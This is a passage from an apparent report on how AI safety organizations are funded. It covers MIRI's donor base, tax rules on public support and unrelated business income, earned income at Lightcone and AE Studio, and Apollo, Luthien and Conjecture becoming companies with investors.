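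MIRI keeps most of its reserves in a broad range of US and foreign stocks and bonds. A broad stock portfolio generally includes large technology companies, so MIRI probably owns a little of the industry whose most advanced research it wants governments to suspend. It has much less reason than Epoch AI to be influenced by its holdings, because they are chosen so that no single industry dominates. The investments also affected MIRI's plans, since good markets in 2024 were one of the two reasons its runway stayed above two years, and bad markets would have shortened it.

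AI stocks are particularly poor insurance against losing an alignment funder, because a crash could reduce an organization's reserves just as its donors cut back. Suppose an organization raises and spends $6 million a year and has $6 million saved. If it loses 60% of its income, its reserves last 20 months. If half of those reserves are in AI stocks that fall by 60% in the same crash, it has $4.2 million left, which lasts 14 months.

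Epoch AI's argument is strongest for money that an organization expects to need only if AI progress accelerates. It doesn't fit money set aside for changing research agendas, which the organization may need in any year. The organization could keep that money in cash and short-term government bonds, and invest only the rest. It would earn less in a boom, but it could drop an agenda during a crash without selling shares at a loss to pay its researchers.

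## Case reports on individual donors

In December 2025, MIRI ran its first fundraiser in six years and asked its donors to pay for its new agenda. Individual donors seldom attach written restrictions to their gifts, so before an organization changes direction, it most needs to know whether they will keep giving. MIRI's fundraiser is perhaps the clearest public test of this in alignment.

In the appeal, MIRI (2025) estimated that it would end the year with $10 million in reserves. Its median budget for 2026 was $8 million, so it needed another $6 million to cover two years of costs. It hoped to get $4.4 million of this from donors, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund offered to match the first $1.6 million.

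MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that the fundraiser fell well short of its goal. About 350 donors gave $1,802,437, which secured the full match and brought the total to $3.4 million. Of these donors, 155 had given to MIRI before and supplied about $1.12 million, or 62% of the donors' money. The other 195 were new and gave about $685,000.

### Whether the old donors followed

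In dollar terms, MIRI's old donors kept supporting it after it changed its agenda. MIRI's *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* (2019) reports that the 2018 fundraiser raised $951,817 from 348 donors. About 37% of that was matching money, so the donors gave roughly $600,000. In 2019 MIRI raised $601,120 from more than 259 donors. The 155 donors who returned in 2025 gave more than either fundraiser raised.

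Most of MIRI's old donors did not follow it to the new agenda. MIRI had at least 348 old donors from 2018 alone, and the 155 who followed equal only 45% of that number. The true share must be lower, because people who gave only in other years also count as old donors. Some of those who stopped giving may have disliked the new agenda, but others could have lost interest or had less money to give at any point in six years.

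The dollar figure may also overstate MIRI's donor support. Donors who had not received an appeal since 2019 might have given several years' worth at once. Spread over six years, $1.12 million is less than $190,000 a year, well below what donors gave in 2018. The match also helped, because each dollar up to $1.6 million brought in another. Donors gave 71% of the money on or after December 25, including $582,427 on the last day. MIRI's first count in January was just over the $1.6 million needed for the full match.

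MIRI also appealed to donors at a good time. Its leaders had just published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller about the dangers of superintelligence, so donors could judge the new agenda by a finished product. The book cost MIRI far more than it earned. Fewer donors might have supported the new agenda in 2023, when MIRI had only a plan.

Even a loyal base of small donors could not support MIRI by itself, because their $1.8 million would pay for less than three months of an $8 million budget. The same amount could pay seven researchers at a smaller organization for a year, at $250,000 each.

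### One donor's share

In January 2026 an anonymous donor offered MIRI $2.9 million to reach its fundraising goal. Soon after, Dustin Moskovitz gave it $10 million, which brought the total raised to $16.3 million. The table adds each source in turn to the $10 million MIRI expected to have at the end of 2025.

| Source | Amount | Share of new money | Reserves so far | Runway at $8M a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
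| Existing reserves | – | – | $10.0M | 15 months |
| About 350 donors | $1.8M | 11% | $11.8M | 18 months |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $1.6M | 10% | $13.4M | 20 months |
| Anonymous donor | $2.9M | 18% | $16.3M | 24 months |
| Dustin Moskovitz | $10.0M | 61% | $26.3M | 39 months |

MIRI had about 350 donors, but its funding was not very diversified. Its revenue concentration was about 0.22 for the December fundraiser alone and about 0.42 with the two later gifts. Moskovitz's fortune was also the source of most of the Open Philanthropy money that covered about 60% of MIRI's budget in 2020. Six years later, after a complete change of agenda, MIRI got about the same share of its new money from largely the same source.

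MIRI became freer to change direction even as its income became more concentrated. It already has Moskovitz's $10 million, and it announced no conditions on how it may spend the money. If he never gives again, MIRI can still operate for about three years at its planned budget. Without his gift, it would have had enough money for two years, which was its target, so he is not a dominant funder.

That could change if MIRI spends the money on growth. It plans to hire more people, and if it spent $12 million a year, the same $26.3 million would last 26 months. If the small donors gave as much every year, they would cover 15% of those costs. MIRI would need another very large gift by 2028, and few people could make one.

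Other organizations rely on several institutional funders. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies robustness and deception in AI systems, obtained more than $30 million in commitments during 2025. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists FAR.AI's main supporters as Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and the AI Safety Fund, which an AI industry body supports. FAR.AI says this mix protects its independence and helps it survive changes in funding.

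FAR.AI did not disclose how much each funder promised, so readers can't check that claim. If the five gave equal amounts, the concentration would be 0.20. If Coefficient Giving promised 80% and the others 5% each, it would be 0.65. Coefficient Giving has supported CSET, so the funders are not entirely separate. FAR.AI planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year, which would roughly double the income it needs when the commitments end.

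### What an outside dollar is worth

When a grantee limits Good Ventures to half of its budget, each outside dollar lets it accept one more from Good Ventures. A stricter limit reduces this amount. If the limit is a fraction c of the budget, each outside dollar lets the grantee accept c/(1 − c) dollars, which is 67 cents at a 40% limit and 25 cents at 20%.

Coefficient Giving has occasionally made this implicit match formal by offering a dollar for each dollar that a grantee raised elsewhere. It also estimated that the gifts it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' own marginal spending on AI safety. The effect of these limits is one of several reasons it gave. However, an outside dollar brings in more money from Good Ventures only if Good Ventures wants to give more and the grantee's limit prevents it.

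The same arithmetic applies when an organization loses outside donors. Suppose it has a budget of $6 million, half of it from Good Ventures, and loses $1 million from other donors when it changes its agenda. To stay within its 50% limit, it must also turn down $1 million from Good Ventures, so it loses a third of its income instead of a sixth. A board could avoid this by applying the limit to an average over several years.

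GiveWell, a nonprofit that recommends charities to donors, limits any one funder to 20% of its operating budget. It still got 66% of its operating funds in 2019 from Open Philanthropy and its 14 largest individual donors. An organization can therefore keep a strict limit without thousands of small donors, but GiveWell was in an unusually strong position because it raised $17.3 million in unrestricted money that year and spent $5.9 million on operations.

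Matching funders can also reward an organization for having many donors. In 2018, MIRI took part in a matching event run by the cryptocurrency project WeTrust. Under the idealized formula behind the event, a project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations. A hundred donors who give $1 each would produce $10,000, while one donor who gives $100 would produce only $100. Real matches are smaller because the organizers have a limited pool. MIRI's 64 donations earned it more than 91% of the matching money, but it received only a little over $31,000 from the campaign.

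### The US public support test

American tax law gives charities another reason to find small donors. A charity that gets too little of its money from the public can become a private foundation, which pays tax on its investment income and follows stricter rules. Its donors also face lower limits on tax deductions.

The IRS's *Instructions for Schedule A (Form 990)* (2025) give the usual test for US charities. A charity passes if at least one third of its support over the current year and the previous four comes from the general public, governments and other public charities. The IRS counts each donor's gifts as public only up to 2% of the charity's total support for that period. It treats a donor, their spouse, certain other relatives and any companies the donor controls as one donor. The 2% limit also applies to private foundations, but not to governments or most publicly supported charities.

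Suppose an alignment organization receives $6 million a year, all of it in gifts. Its support over five years is $30 million, so the IRS counts at most $600,000 from any one donor as public support.

| Donors | Gifts over five years | Amount that counts as public |
|---|---|---|
| One private foundation | $24M | $0.6M |
| Two individuals giving $1.5M each | $3M | $1.2M |
| 300 small donors | $3M | $3M |
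| Total | $30M | $4.8M (16%) |

The organization fails the one-third test. It can still qualify with 10% or more public support if the facts and circumstances show that it is publicly supported. For instance, the IRS looks at whether it continually asks the public for money and whether its board represents a broad range of interests. To reach one third with the same total support, it would have to replace $5.2 million of the foundation's money with small gifts, or about $1 million a year. MIRI's small donors gave more than that in one month, but most alignment organizations are less well known.

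If every donor gives more than 2%, an organization needs at least 17 of them to reach one third. Small gifts count in full, so each dollar of them lets the organization accept roughly two dollars that don't count. An organization that relies on the 10% route needs fewer small gifts but has to argue that it qualifies.

An unexpected gift can make a charity that passes the public support test fail it. Suppose the small donors had given $9 million and the foundation $18 million. Public support would then be $10.8 million, or 36%. If a new donor added $10 million, the total would rise to $40 million and each donor's limit to $800,000. Public support would be $12.2 million, or 30.5%, and the charity would fail.

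Under the rules on unusual grants, a charity can leave out a large gift from a disinterested person if the charity's public support attracted it, its size was unexpected, and counting it would endanger the charity's status. The Tax Adviser explains that the gift is then excluded from both public support and total support, so the charity in the example would remain at 36%. A dominant funder's regular grant would be hard to describe as unexpected.

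Charities also have some time to fix a shortfall in public support. New ones don't have to pass the public support test during their first five years. After that, a charity that passes in one year keeps its public charity status through the next, and the IRS's *Implementation of Form 990* (2011) describes losing that status as a risk for charities that fail two years in a row. If small donors left after an organization changed its agenda, its five-year average would fall gradually, giving the organization more time.

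Passing the test is weak evidence of independence, because a charity can pass while one funder supplies nearly two thirds of its money. The result also depends on the legal route a gift takes. If a wealthy donor gives through a publicly supported charity that makes its own grants, the IRS may count the whole amount as public support, even if the recipient would have to close without that donor.

### Donors who lose money together

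Having hundreds of donors gives an organization little protection if they all made their money in the same way. Many of MIRI's donors hold cryptocurrency. MIRI raised $2.5 million in its 2017 fundraiser, when cryptocurrency prices were high. A year later, prices had fallen and it raised less than $1 million, with only about 6% coming from holders of cryptocurrency. MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* reports that some donors were waiting for a better price for ether before giving again. The boom of 2021 then brought MIRI almost $20 million. Prices were down again for much of the last quarter of 2025, and MIRI thought this might have reduced gifts to its December appeal.

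Unlike a slump, a donor's bankruptcy can cost an organization money it has already received, as well as future gifts. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, collapsed in November 2022, and he was later sentenced to 25 years in prison for fraud. He had been one of the main funders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its donations and supports much AI safety work. Grantees lost money that FTX's charitable arm had promised them, and the managers of the bankrupt company asked recipients to return its donations.

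Under US bankruptcy law, a trustee can generally recover gifts that an insolvent company made in the two years before it filed for bankruptcy. The recipient's honesty is a weak defence, because a charity usually gives the donor nothing of equal value in return. Suppose an organization that spends $6 million a year has $3 million in reserves, $2 million of which came from such a donor. If it loses 60% of its income, its reserves would last ten months. If it also has to repay the $2 million, they would last just over three. An organization that receives a large gift from a risky business could exclude part of it from its runway calculation for two years, although claims under state law can cover older gifts.

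The next large group of donors will have made their money in AI. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that Anthropic listed its shares at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, worth $112 billion at the listing price. Anthropic also matches gifts of equity from its 5,300 employees, but many of them cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, estimates that AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI list (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). Much of that will presumably go to causes other than AI safety.

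A few hundred such donors could be very useful to an alignment organization that wants to change direction, because they would probably disagree with one another about research. But they would all hold the same few stocks. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, although he and Cari Tuna have moved that stake into a nonprofit. A fall in AI valuations could therefore reduce the employees' giving and his at the same time. Gifts from employees could also create a conflict of interest for an organization that evaluates their employer, and METR refuses gifts from people who work at AI companies.

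### Time and visible results

Small gifts take a lot of organizing. For Facebook's Giving Tuesday event in 2018, MIRI prepared a tip sheet, and supporters set alarms for a 5 a.m. start. Facebook's $7 million matching pool ran out within 16 seconds, and by then 11 of MIRI's donors had made gifts worth $40,072. MIRI took part in two other matching campaigns that season and encouraged donors to claim matches from their employers. Fundraising staff and volunteers did most of this work instead of researchers, but it still took money or unpaid time.

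The average gift in MIRI's 2025 fundraiser was about $5,150. MIRI would need more than 1,900 extra gifts of that size to replace Moskovitz's gift. When it missed its $6 million goal, it expected to spend a lot of time raising money in 2026. The large gifts from the anonymous donor and Moskovitz saved it that work, so they gave its leaders more time for other work as well as extending MIRI's runway.

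The timing of small gifts also makes planning harder. Most of the money arrived in the last week of December, so MIRI entered the month unsure whether it could hire one or two people for its communications team or many more. An organization that depended on such a fundraiser every year would not know its budget until the year began.

Donors can also influence research by asking to see results. In 2018 MIRI decided to keep most of its research private by default because it worried that publishing it could speed up dangerous AI. Several donors told MIRI that they disagreed with this policy or could no longer judge whether its work deserved their money. MIRI's 2019 fundraiser raised $601,120 against a goal of $1 million.

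MIRI could not tell how much of the shortfall came from secrecy, because it also had one matching campaign that year instead of three, and new US tax laws had changed when some supporters gave. The success of its fundraisers usually depends on one to four large donors, and in 2019 it received no gift over $100,000. A single $400,000 gift could have closed the gap, regardless of what other donors thought about secrecy.

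Still, an organization that relies on small donors has a reason to prefer research it can show them. MIRI's 2025 fundraiser was therefore an easy test of donor loyalty, because MIRI had moved from private technical work to books, interviews and draft treaties that anyone can read. An organization that moved from published experiments to confidential theory could lose many more donors.

One remedy is to let a trusted evaluator read the private work and advise donors. Lightcone Commons, the funding platform that Moskovitz backs, lets funders defer to evaluators and split the cost of a project with others, without committing money in advance. This could save organizations from explaining themselves to each donor separately. But if most funders defer to the same few evaluators, an organization that loses an evaluator's approval could lose all of those funders at once.

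Most of the appeals from late 2026 are for work adjacent to alignment research. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, argues that underfunded advocacy groups can develop a scarcity mindset and pass up ambitious plans. Gates was raising money for these groups, but Redwood's hesitation over a $1 million dataset suggests that research organizations can have the same problem. Mowshowitz and Balsa Research (2026), in *Giving Tuesday*, asked for $650,000 for Balsa, a small policy group. Balsa had received enough in late 2025 to expand, hired a full-time analyst in May, and was appealing again by December. An alignment organization that hires after one good fundraiser will likewise have to cover the new salary every year, including the year it changes its agenda.

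## Case reports on earned income

A customer can pay an organization for one thing without approving of anything else it does, but few donors would give money on those terms. In October 2025 three authors published *Deciding to Win*, a report on reforming the US Democratic Party, on a website that Lightcone Infrastructure had built for them in a week. Lightcone runs LessWrong, a discussion site where many alignment researchers publish. The authors' team had Lightcone add a disclaimer to its own account of the project, stating that they had hired Lightcone solely because it could build an excellent website quickly and that they did not endorse its other activities or its philosophical views.

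An alignment organization might pay for an unpopular research agenda by selling products or services, although a young business rarely makes enough profit to do this. Some organizations have run a side business, others have turned their research into products, and Conjecture, a London company, persuaded investors to back its research from the start. Most of the evidence comes from these organizations' own announcements, job advertisements and appeals for money, which describe their motives at length but seldom include full financial accounts.

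### A venue that almost covers its costs

Lightcone publishes unusually detailed finances, though it is not a research group. Besides LessWrong, it runs Lighthaven, a 30,000-square-foot campus in Berkeley that it rents out for conferences and residential programs. Lighthaven earned about $3.2 million in 2025 and cost about $3.6 million, including $1 million of mortgage interest. Donations covered the $400,000 gap. Donors also paid $1.7 million for LessWrong and other projects, and $1 million for mortgage interest that Lightcone had put off from 2024.

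Customers paid Lightcone $3.2 million that year, about half of the $6.3 million it spent. Lightcone could not have moved any of this money to LessWrong because Lighthaven's costs exceeded it, although the income would look like healthy diversification in a tax filing. Without the mortgage interest, the venue would have had about $600,000 left over, enough to pay for a third of Lightcone's other work.

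The venue also exposes LessWrong to downturns in the events business. If rental income had been 20% lower, Lighthaven would have earned $640,000 less. Lightcone could have saved some of that on cleaning and catering, but the mortgage would have cost the same. If it couldn't cut costs at all or raise more from donors, it would have had to take $640,000 from its other projects, more than a third of their budget. Donations might well fall at the same time, since many events at Lighthaven are for people who work on AI risk and presumably depend on some of the same donors.

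Lightcone has already lost a large funder. Eli Rose, who led Open Philanthropy's evaluation of it, said Good Ventures decided to leave this broad area of giving before his team had decided whether to continue supporting Lightcone. He wasn't sure what the team would have decided, but he thought LessWrong had been strongly positive for AI safety. Private donors and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, not customers of its Lighthaven venue, kept Lightcone open. Lightcone said it would probably close and sell the venue if it raised less than $1.4 million for 2026. By June, its *Our 2026 Fundraiser* showed $1,457,155 in donations.

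Some of its paid programs do help the rest of its work. In November 2025, 41 writers paid to attend Inkhaven, a residency at Lighthaven where they had to publish a blog post every day. The residency nearly covered its costs, and the participants wrote 212 of the 748 posts on LessWrong that month. LessOnline, a yearly conference for bloggers, made a profit of $50,000 to $100,000 in its second year and took about half as much of the core team's effort as in its first. The multitask model predicts less distraction when paid work and the mission help each other like this. But the profit from LessOnline would pay for less than five months of one researcher's time at $250,000 a year.

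### A consultancy that pays for research

AE Studio, a software consultancy, is a better example of customers paying for a change of research agenda. According to *About AE*, the company started in 2016 without outside investors and later began internal research on brain-computer interfaces, devices that connect the brain to a computer. Its leaders hoped these would enhance human intelligence in time to help solve alignment. In 2022, as OpenAI released successive language models, they decided that the devices would probably arrive too late and moved the research to alignment.

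AE Studio doesn't mention needing a grantmaker's approval to change its research direction. Its clients bought apps and predictive models, so most had no reason to care what its internal research team studied. AE Studio argues that a profitable consultancy lets it pursue promising directions that others overlook. Its history supports this, but doesn't show whether a grantmaker would have objected to the change.

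AE Studio says that it reinvests its consulting profits in alignment research, but not how much. In September 2025 its alignment page listed ten people, including the chief executive, and AE Studio's *Alignment Scientist/Engineer*, a job advertisement, offers $180,000 to $240,000. Ten such salaries would cost roughly $1.8 million to $2.4 million a year. At a profit margin of 10%, the consultancy would need sales of $18 million to $24 million to cover them. AE Studio's *Alignment Research Manager* describes the firm as having 160 people, so the required sales would be about $110,000 to $150,000 per employee, which seems achievable. The true cost could be lower if some of the ten also worked for clients, or higher once computing is included.

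AE Studio's consulting profits no longer pay for all of its alignment research. In September 2025 it called this work "self-funded and independent", but by November 2026 it described the team as "Independent and grant-funded". It has also founded a nonprofit, the AI Alignment Foundation, whose funders include the UK AI Security Institute, the Amaranth Foundation and the AI company Anthropic. Consulting profits may have been too small for the research AE Studio wanted to do, or it may have seen no reason to turn down grants. Its business could still support a small team for a while if grantmakers disliked a new research direction.

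An existing research organization would find AE Studio's model hard to copy. AE Studio ran its consultancy for six years before it began alignment research, and most of its staff work for clients. An alignment group that started a consultancy to pay for ten researchers might end up managing 150 other people. Consulting income could also shrink, because clients may pay less for programmers as AI systems write more of the code. Some of AE Studio's clients, such as the interpretability company Goodfire, work in the field, which makes client work somewhat less of a distraction from research. But the more of its clients work on AI safety, the more likely its consulting income and grants are to fall at the same time.

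### Tax on unrelated business income

A US charity that ran a consultancy would have to pay tax on its profits. The law taxes income from any business that a charity runs regularly and that isn't substantially related to its charitable purpose, even if the charity spends the profit on that purpose. The federal rate is 21%, the same as for ordinary corporations, so a charity that made $1 million from unrelated consulting would owe about $210,000 and have $790,000 left, enough for three researchers at $250,000 each instead of four.

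The law exempts most dividends, interest and royalties. It also exempts rent from buildings, unless the owner provides substantial services, as a hotel does, or bought the building with borrowed money. Lighthaven provides such services and has a mortgage, so income from events unrelated to Lightcone's purpose could be taxable. But events that advance that purpose may count as related, and the venue as a whole made no profit in 2025.

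A charity pays no tax on income from research it does for the federal government or a state. If it mainly does fundamental research and makes the results freely available, it also pays no tax on income from research for private clients. An alignment group that published everything might qualify for this second exemption, but one that sold confidential tests could not rely on it, because routine product testing doesn't count as research under the rules.

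A charity that does too much unrelated business can lose its exempt status, though the law sets no fixed percentage. Many charities therefore put a large business in a separate company that they own. The company pays tax on its profit and can pass the rest to the charity as untaxed dividends.

An ordinary company can sometimes pay less tax than a charity when it funds research from consulting income. The company can generally deduct its researchers' salaries, so if it spends its whole surplus on research, it has little profit left to tax. A charity that runs a consultancy as an unrelated business can deduct only the costs of that business, not the research it pays for. But the company gives up tax-deductible donations and most general support.

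The tax is a smaller obstacle than the size of the business. Suppose an organization that spends $6 million a year wants profits to replace the 60% of its income that it expects to lose by changing its agenda. It needs $3.6 million a year after tax:

| Profit margin | Sales needed without tax | Sales needed with 21% tax |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $72M | $91M |
| 10% | $36M | $46M |
| 20% | $18M | $23M |
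| 50% | $7.2M | $9.1M |

A consultancy or a conference venue would have to be several times larger than the research group it supports. Software can have much higher margins because another copy costs little to make, so an alignment group that wants to fund itself through sales has good reason to look for a software product.

### Apollo Research becomes a company

Apollo Research left its fiscal sponsor and became a public benefit corporation in January 2026. Apollo Research (2026) explains the change mainly as a way to grow. Demand for its research and its tests of AI models was rising quickly, and its leaders thought a nonprofit would struggle to meet it. They expect AI safety to become a large market and want to influence how that market develops. They don't mention wanting to escape a funder's preferences.

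Apollo's first products are tools for monitoring and controlling AI coding agents, which write and run software with little supervision. The investment firm 50Y led its first funding round, and nine other investors joined, including Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures and the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson. Apollo turned down some offers and didn't announce how much it raised. Philanthropy will still pay for part of its governance work and some of its research.

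Donors had paid for Apollo's work before the conversion, and a charity can't simply give its assets to a company, because the company's shareholders would then profit from tax-exempt money. Apollo hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property it wanted to take with it, and the new company paid the nonprofit that amount. An outside valuation is better than letting the founders name a price, but the value of early research code depends on products that don't exist yet. Outsiders also can't judge the result, because Apollo published neither the price nor the method. The nonprofit will spend its remaining money on its mission, perhaps by supporting other researchers who evaluate AI models.

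From 2023 onward, Apollo told foundations that it might become a company. This disclosure matters for a group that depends on grants, because a funder that learns of such a plan only afterwards may feel that it has subsidized a start-up. It also suggests that general support let Apollo prepare to change its legal form as well as its research agenda.

Apollo is building a product team separate from its researchers, roughly in line with Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. This should protect researchers' time, but Apollo still has a financial reason to keep believing in monitoring. If its researchers concluded in 2028 that monitoring would fail on much more capable AI systems, its salespeople would have to explain that conclusion to customers, and its investors' shares would be worth less.

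Luthien, a smaller AI safety group that wants to sell products for coding agents, announced a similar change and explained its reasons more directly. Luthien (2026) had joined Seldon Lab, a San Francisco start-up program that accepts only for-profit companies. It also found that grantmakers moved more slowly than its market, and it was still waiting for the IRS to confirm that donations to it were tax-deductible. The change let Luthien avoid the delays of grantmaking, but it was also a condition of Seldon Lab's backing.

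Ought was a nonprofit that studied how to get trustworthy answers from AI systems by breaking hard questions into smaller ones. This work led to Elicit, an AI assistant that finds and summarizes scientific papers, and in 2023 Elicit became a separate public benefit corporation. Its customers want accurate summaries, a goal that overlaps with Ought's original question but is much narrower. They have no particular reason to pay for a new approach to alignment that wouldn't improve the product.

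### What a mission seat can block

Apollo has tried to protect its purpose by reserving board seats. One of the board's three current seats is a "mission seat" for someone independent of the company and its funders. Its first holder is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Unlike the other directors, mission directors have a special mandate that lets them put the mission first. If the board grows to six, the sixth seat will also be a mission seat.

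If the board decides by simple majority, Kokotajlo can't stop the other two directors when they agree, but he has the deciding vote when they disagree. On a board of six, the two mission directors would need one ally to block a proposal, because a tied vote fails, and two allies to pass one. Mission directors can therefore block a sale of the company more easily than they can make it abandon a profitable product.

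A company's charter can give mission directors more power, such as a veto over mergers or changes to the public purpose. Apollo's announcement lists no vetoes, though it says work on further safeguards continues. A director without a veto can still see the company's accounts, question its managers and resign publicly. A public resignation would embarrass a company whose business is safety.

Luthien is registered in Delaware, where a company's board has to approve a merger or a change to the charter before shareholders vote on it. A mission director who can win a majority of the board, or who holds a veto, can therefore block either one. But shareholders normally elect the directors and can remove them, so a mission seat is secure only if the charter gives someone else the right to fill it. Shareholders with at least 2% of an unlisted company can sue its directors for neglecting the public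 purpose, but donors and the public can't.

Luthien's charter does allow an outside body, a "Mission Guardian Entity", to elect a mission director. However, Luthien has postponed the appointment and set no deadline for it. In the meantime it relies on its founders, whose shares carry seven votes each. If the founders own a fraction f of the shares, they can outvote everyone else as long as

7f > 1 − f,

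which means that they need just over one eighth of the company. They could sell 87% of it and still choose most of the directors. This leaves the founders very free to change direction, but it does nothing to protect the mission if they are the ones who lose interest in it.

A mission seat can remove a legal obstacle to changing the research agenda, but no arrangement of seats or votes can make customers renew or investors buy more shares. Investors typically expect the money from a first round to last a year or two. A company that has no profits by then has to raise more, and new investors can ask for board changes as a condition of investing.

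### Conjecture and its investors

Conjecture's history shows how that practical obstacle can affect a company controlled by its founders. Three founders and five early employees opened it in March 2022, and it raised about $10 million that year, mostly from investors, including Patrick and John Collison, founders of the payments company Stripe, and Sam Bankman-Fried of FTX. Conjecture's founders believed a company with products could raise money quickly and still leave researchers as free as possible. They kept a large majority of the votes and full control of the board, and told investors they intended to keep both indefinitely.

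At least some of Conjecture's investors were interested in the research itself. Plural, the firm through which Ian Hogarth invested, described alignment as a major unsolved problem that needs technical and scientific breakthroughs. Conjecture therefore began with about as much independence as a company with outside money could have.

Conjecture (2022) reviewed its first eight months that November and concluded that most of its work had not made meaningful progress on alignment. It also reported that it had concentrated its fundraising on the field's established funders, who took much longer than expected and used up its senior staff's time. It then spent a few months "over-optimizing our research to be legible to funders", which slowed the research.

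This is unusually direct evidence that funders can influence research without asking for anything. Conjecture guessed badly at what funders wanted, and later decided that polished papers helped its fundraising less than it had expected. It also admitted that it had polished its work partly to avoid embarrassment, so funders were not the only cause. Conjecture was describing how it presented its research and how fast it worked, and didn't say that funders made it choose different questions.

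Conjecture concluded in a review of its work that it should have started building products sooner and sought more venture capital. It set up a product arm, Lemma Labs, which was meant to use the company's software without taking resources from research. An investor can also be a donor, as Sam Bankman-Fried was, and his company FTX went bankrupt less than two weeks before Conjecture published the review.

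Its research agenda changed several times:

- It began with interpretability, theories of how language models work, and the study of how alignment researchers reason. It also ran Refine, a program meant to produce radically new research agendas, and ended it after one group of participants because it hadn't produced them.
- In November 2022 it said that limited funding had led it to focus on one unifying agenda. It soon turned to "cognitive emulation", an attempt to build AI systems that reason in limited and humanlike ways. Several interpretability researchers left after this change.
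- In December 2024 Leahy and Alfour (2024), in *Conjecture*, presented the company's plan for "cognitive software". They argued that developers should treat AI as software that people can understand, test and maintain. The company was also promoting Tactics, a tool for building AI applications.

Built In's company profile *Conjecture* lists 17 employees and describes a firm that works closely with large businesses. *The Man Who Built AI Says It Could Kill Us All*, a Substack post by gcoleman86, reports that chief executive Connor Leahy left in March 2026 to become US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence.

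Conjecture clearly could change direction, and no public account describes an investor trying to stop it. Its reasons for changing are harder to establish. By late 2022 its leaders had concluded that the early research wasn't working, which is a good reason to drop it. But Conjecture also needed something to sell, and each change brought the research closer to a product. Leahy and Alfour argue that making AI understandable to people would make it both safer and more useful to businesses. If they are right, the company gave up nothing by following its customers, but they also had a strong financial reason to find the argument convincing.

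Two anonymous critics argued in 2023 that Conjecture's research was weak and that it had grown too fast, from four people to at least 22 in little more than a year, before it had found a promising direction. They expected this growth to make future changes harder, because managers would have more people to look after and staff would defend their own projects. They also objected that Conjecture had no clear plan for when profit and safety conflicted, and suggested that control should pass to an outside board if the company became very valuable.

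Conjecture called the post a "hit piece" and complained that it attacked outdated plans and relied on private conversations that Conjecture couldn't answer. An outside commenter argued that a company making long-shot bets should expect most of them to fail early on, and that Conjecture's investors seemed sympathetic to the mission. Another replied that it was reasonable to assume venture capitalists want profits until someone shows otherwise.

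Readers can't check the critics' private sources, but the warning about growth doesn't depend on them. Conjecture's size, about 20 staff, didn't prevent it from changing its agenda, but it lost some of its best-known researchers in the process, as Redwood did when it gave up interpretability. The critics also reported that Conjecture had tried and largely failed to raise a second round from investors sympathetic to effective altruism, which left it more dependent on ordinary venture capital. The founders' votes didn't protect them from that dependence.

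### Arguments for companies and replies to them

Founders usually begin by pointing out that investors have far more to spend than the donors who care about alignment, and can fund a company that no foundation would support. Successful companies could also create new donors, as earlier technology companies did, and train people who go on to start other safety projects. If businesses start paying for AI safety, a safety company can grow as AI does, without asking Coefficient Giving for a larger grant each year.

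The critics' best reply is that a venture fund expects most of its companies to fail and relies on a few enormous successes to pay for the rest. Suppose a safety company can choose between a steady business certainly worth $30 million and a gamble with a 5% chance of being worth $1 billion and a 95% chance of being worth nothing. The gamble is worth $50 million on average. An investor with 30 independent companies taking such gambles has about a 79% chance of at least one success, and will probably prefer the gambles. But the gamble would very likely close the safety company, whereas the steady business could pay for a research team for many years.

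Founders with enough votes can refuse the gamble, but they may still find that nobody wants to invest in a company with modest prospects. This is not a problem if the company already earns enough to do without investors. AE Studio had built a profitable business before it changed its agenda, so it did not depend on investors when it did. Apollo and Conjecture took investors' money before they had enough profit to support themselves, so they needed their investors in much the same way that a nonprofit needs its dominant funder.

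Critics also doubt that customers will pay for the most important research. A business that uses coding agents will pay to stop them from deleting its files, but it has much less reason to pay for theory about systems that don't exist yet, particularly if its competitors would benefit just as much. Apollo responds by choosing products whose methods should carry over to more capable systems, and by keeping philanthropic money for some of the work that customers won't buy. This could work well as long as foundations remain willing to fund research inside a company whose shareholders may profit from it.

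Another criticism is that useful AI products attract more investment to AI in general, and so speed up the development that alignment researchers worry about. Conjecture promised not to build models for its products that go beyond the state of the art, which reduces this risk. But a company that follows such a rule may lose customers to rivals that don't, or have to pay the leading AI companies for access to their models. A monitoring tool probably speeds up AI development less than a general AI assistant does, though it can also make AI agents easier to sell by making them safer.

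Becoming a company is also hard to undo. A company that regrets taking investors' money has to persuade them to sell their shares and have enough cash to buy them, whereas a nonprofit that falls out with its main funder can decline the next grant and owes nothing more once it has settled any restricted money.

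## Case reports on money and access from AI companies

An AI company can support an alignment organization by paying it or by giving it things that are hard to buy, such as early access to a new model. METR refuses the companies' money but uses their models for free. Epoch AI sells work to several AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. Both organizations publish their rules for dealing with AI companies and admit some of the problems with these arrangements. But most of the evidence comes from the organizations themselves, and an organization that dropped a research question to please a company would have little reason to announce it.

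### METR's free tokens

METR gets most of its funding from donations. Its supporters include the Audacious Project, a funding program housed at TED, and foundations such as Packard, Pew and Schmidt Sciences. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, but it relies on them for access to unreleased models and for what it calls "significant free tokens," which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering.

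METR doesn't put a value on the tokens. Suppose an evaluator receives $6 million a year in donations and uses free tokens that would cost $3 million at list prices. None of its cash comes from AI companies, but they supply a third of its resources. If they stopped, it would have to raise another $3 million a year or run far fewer experiments.

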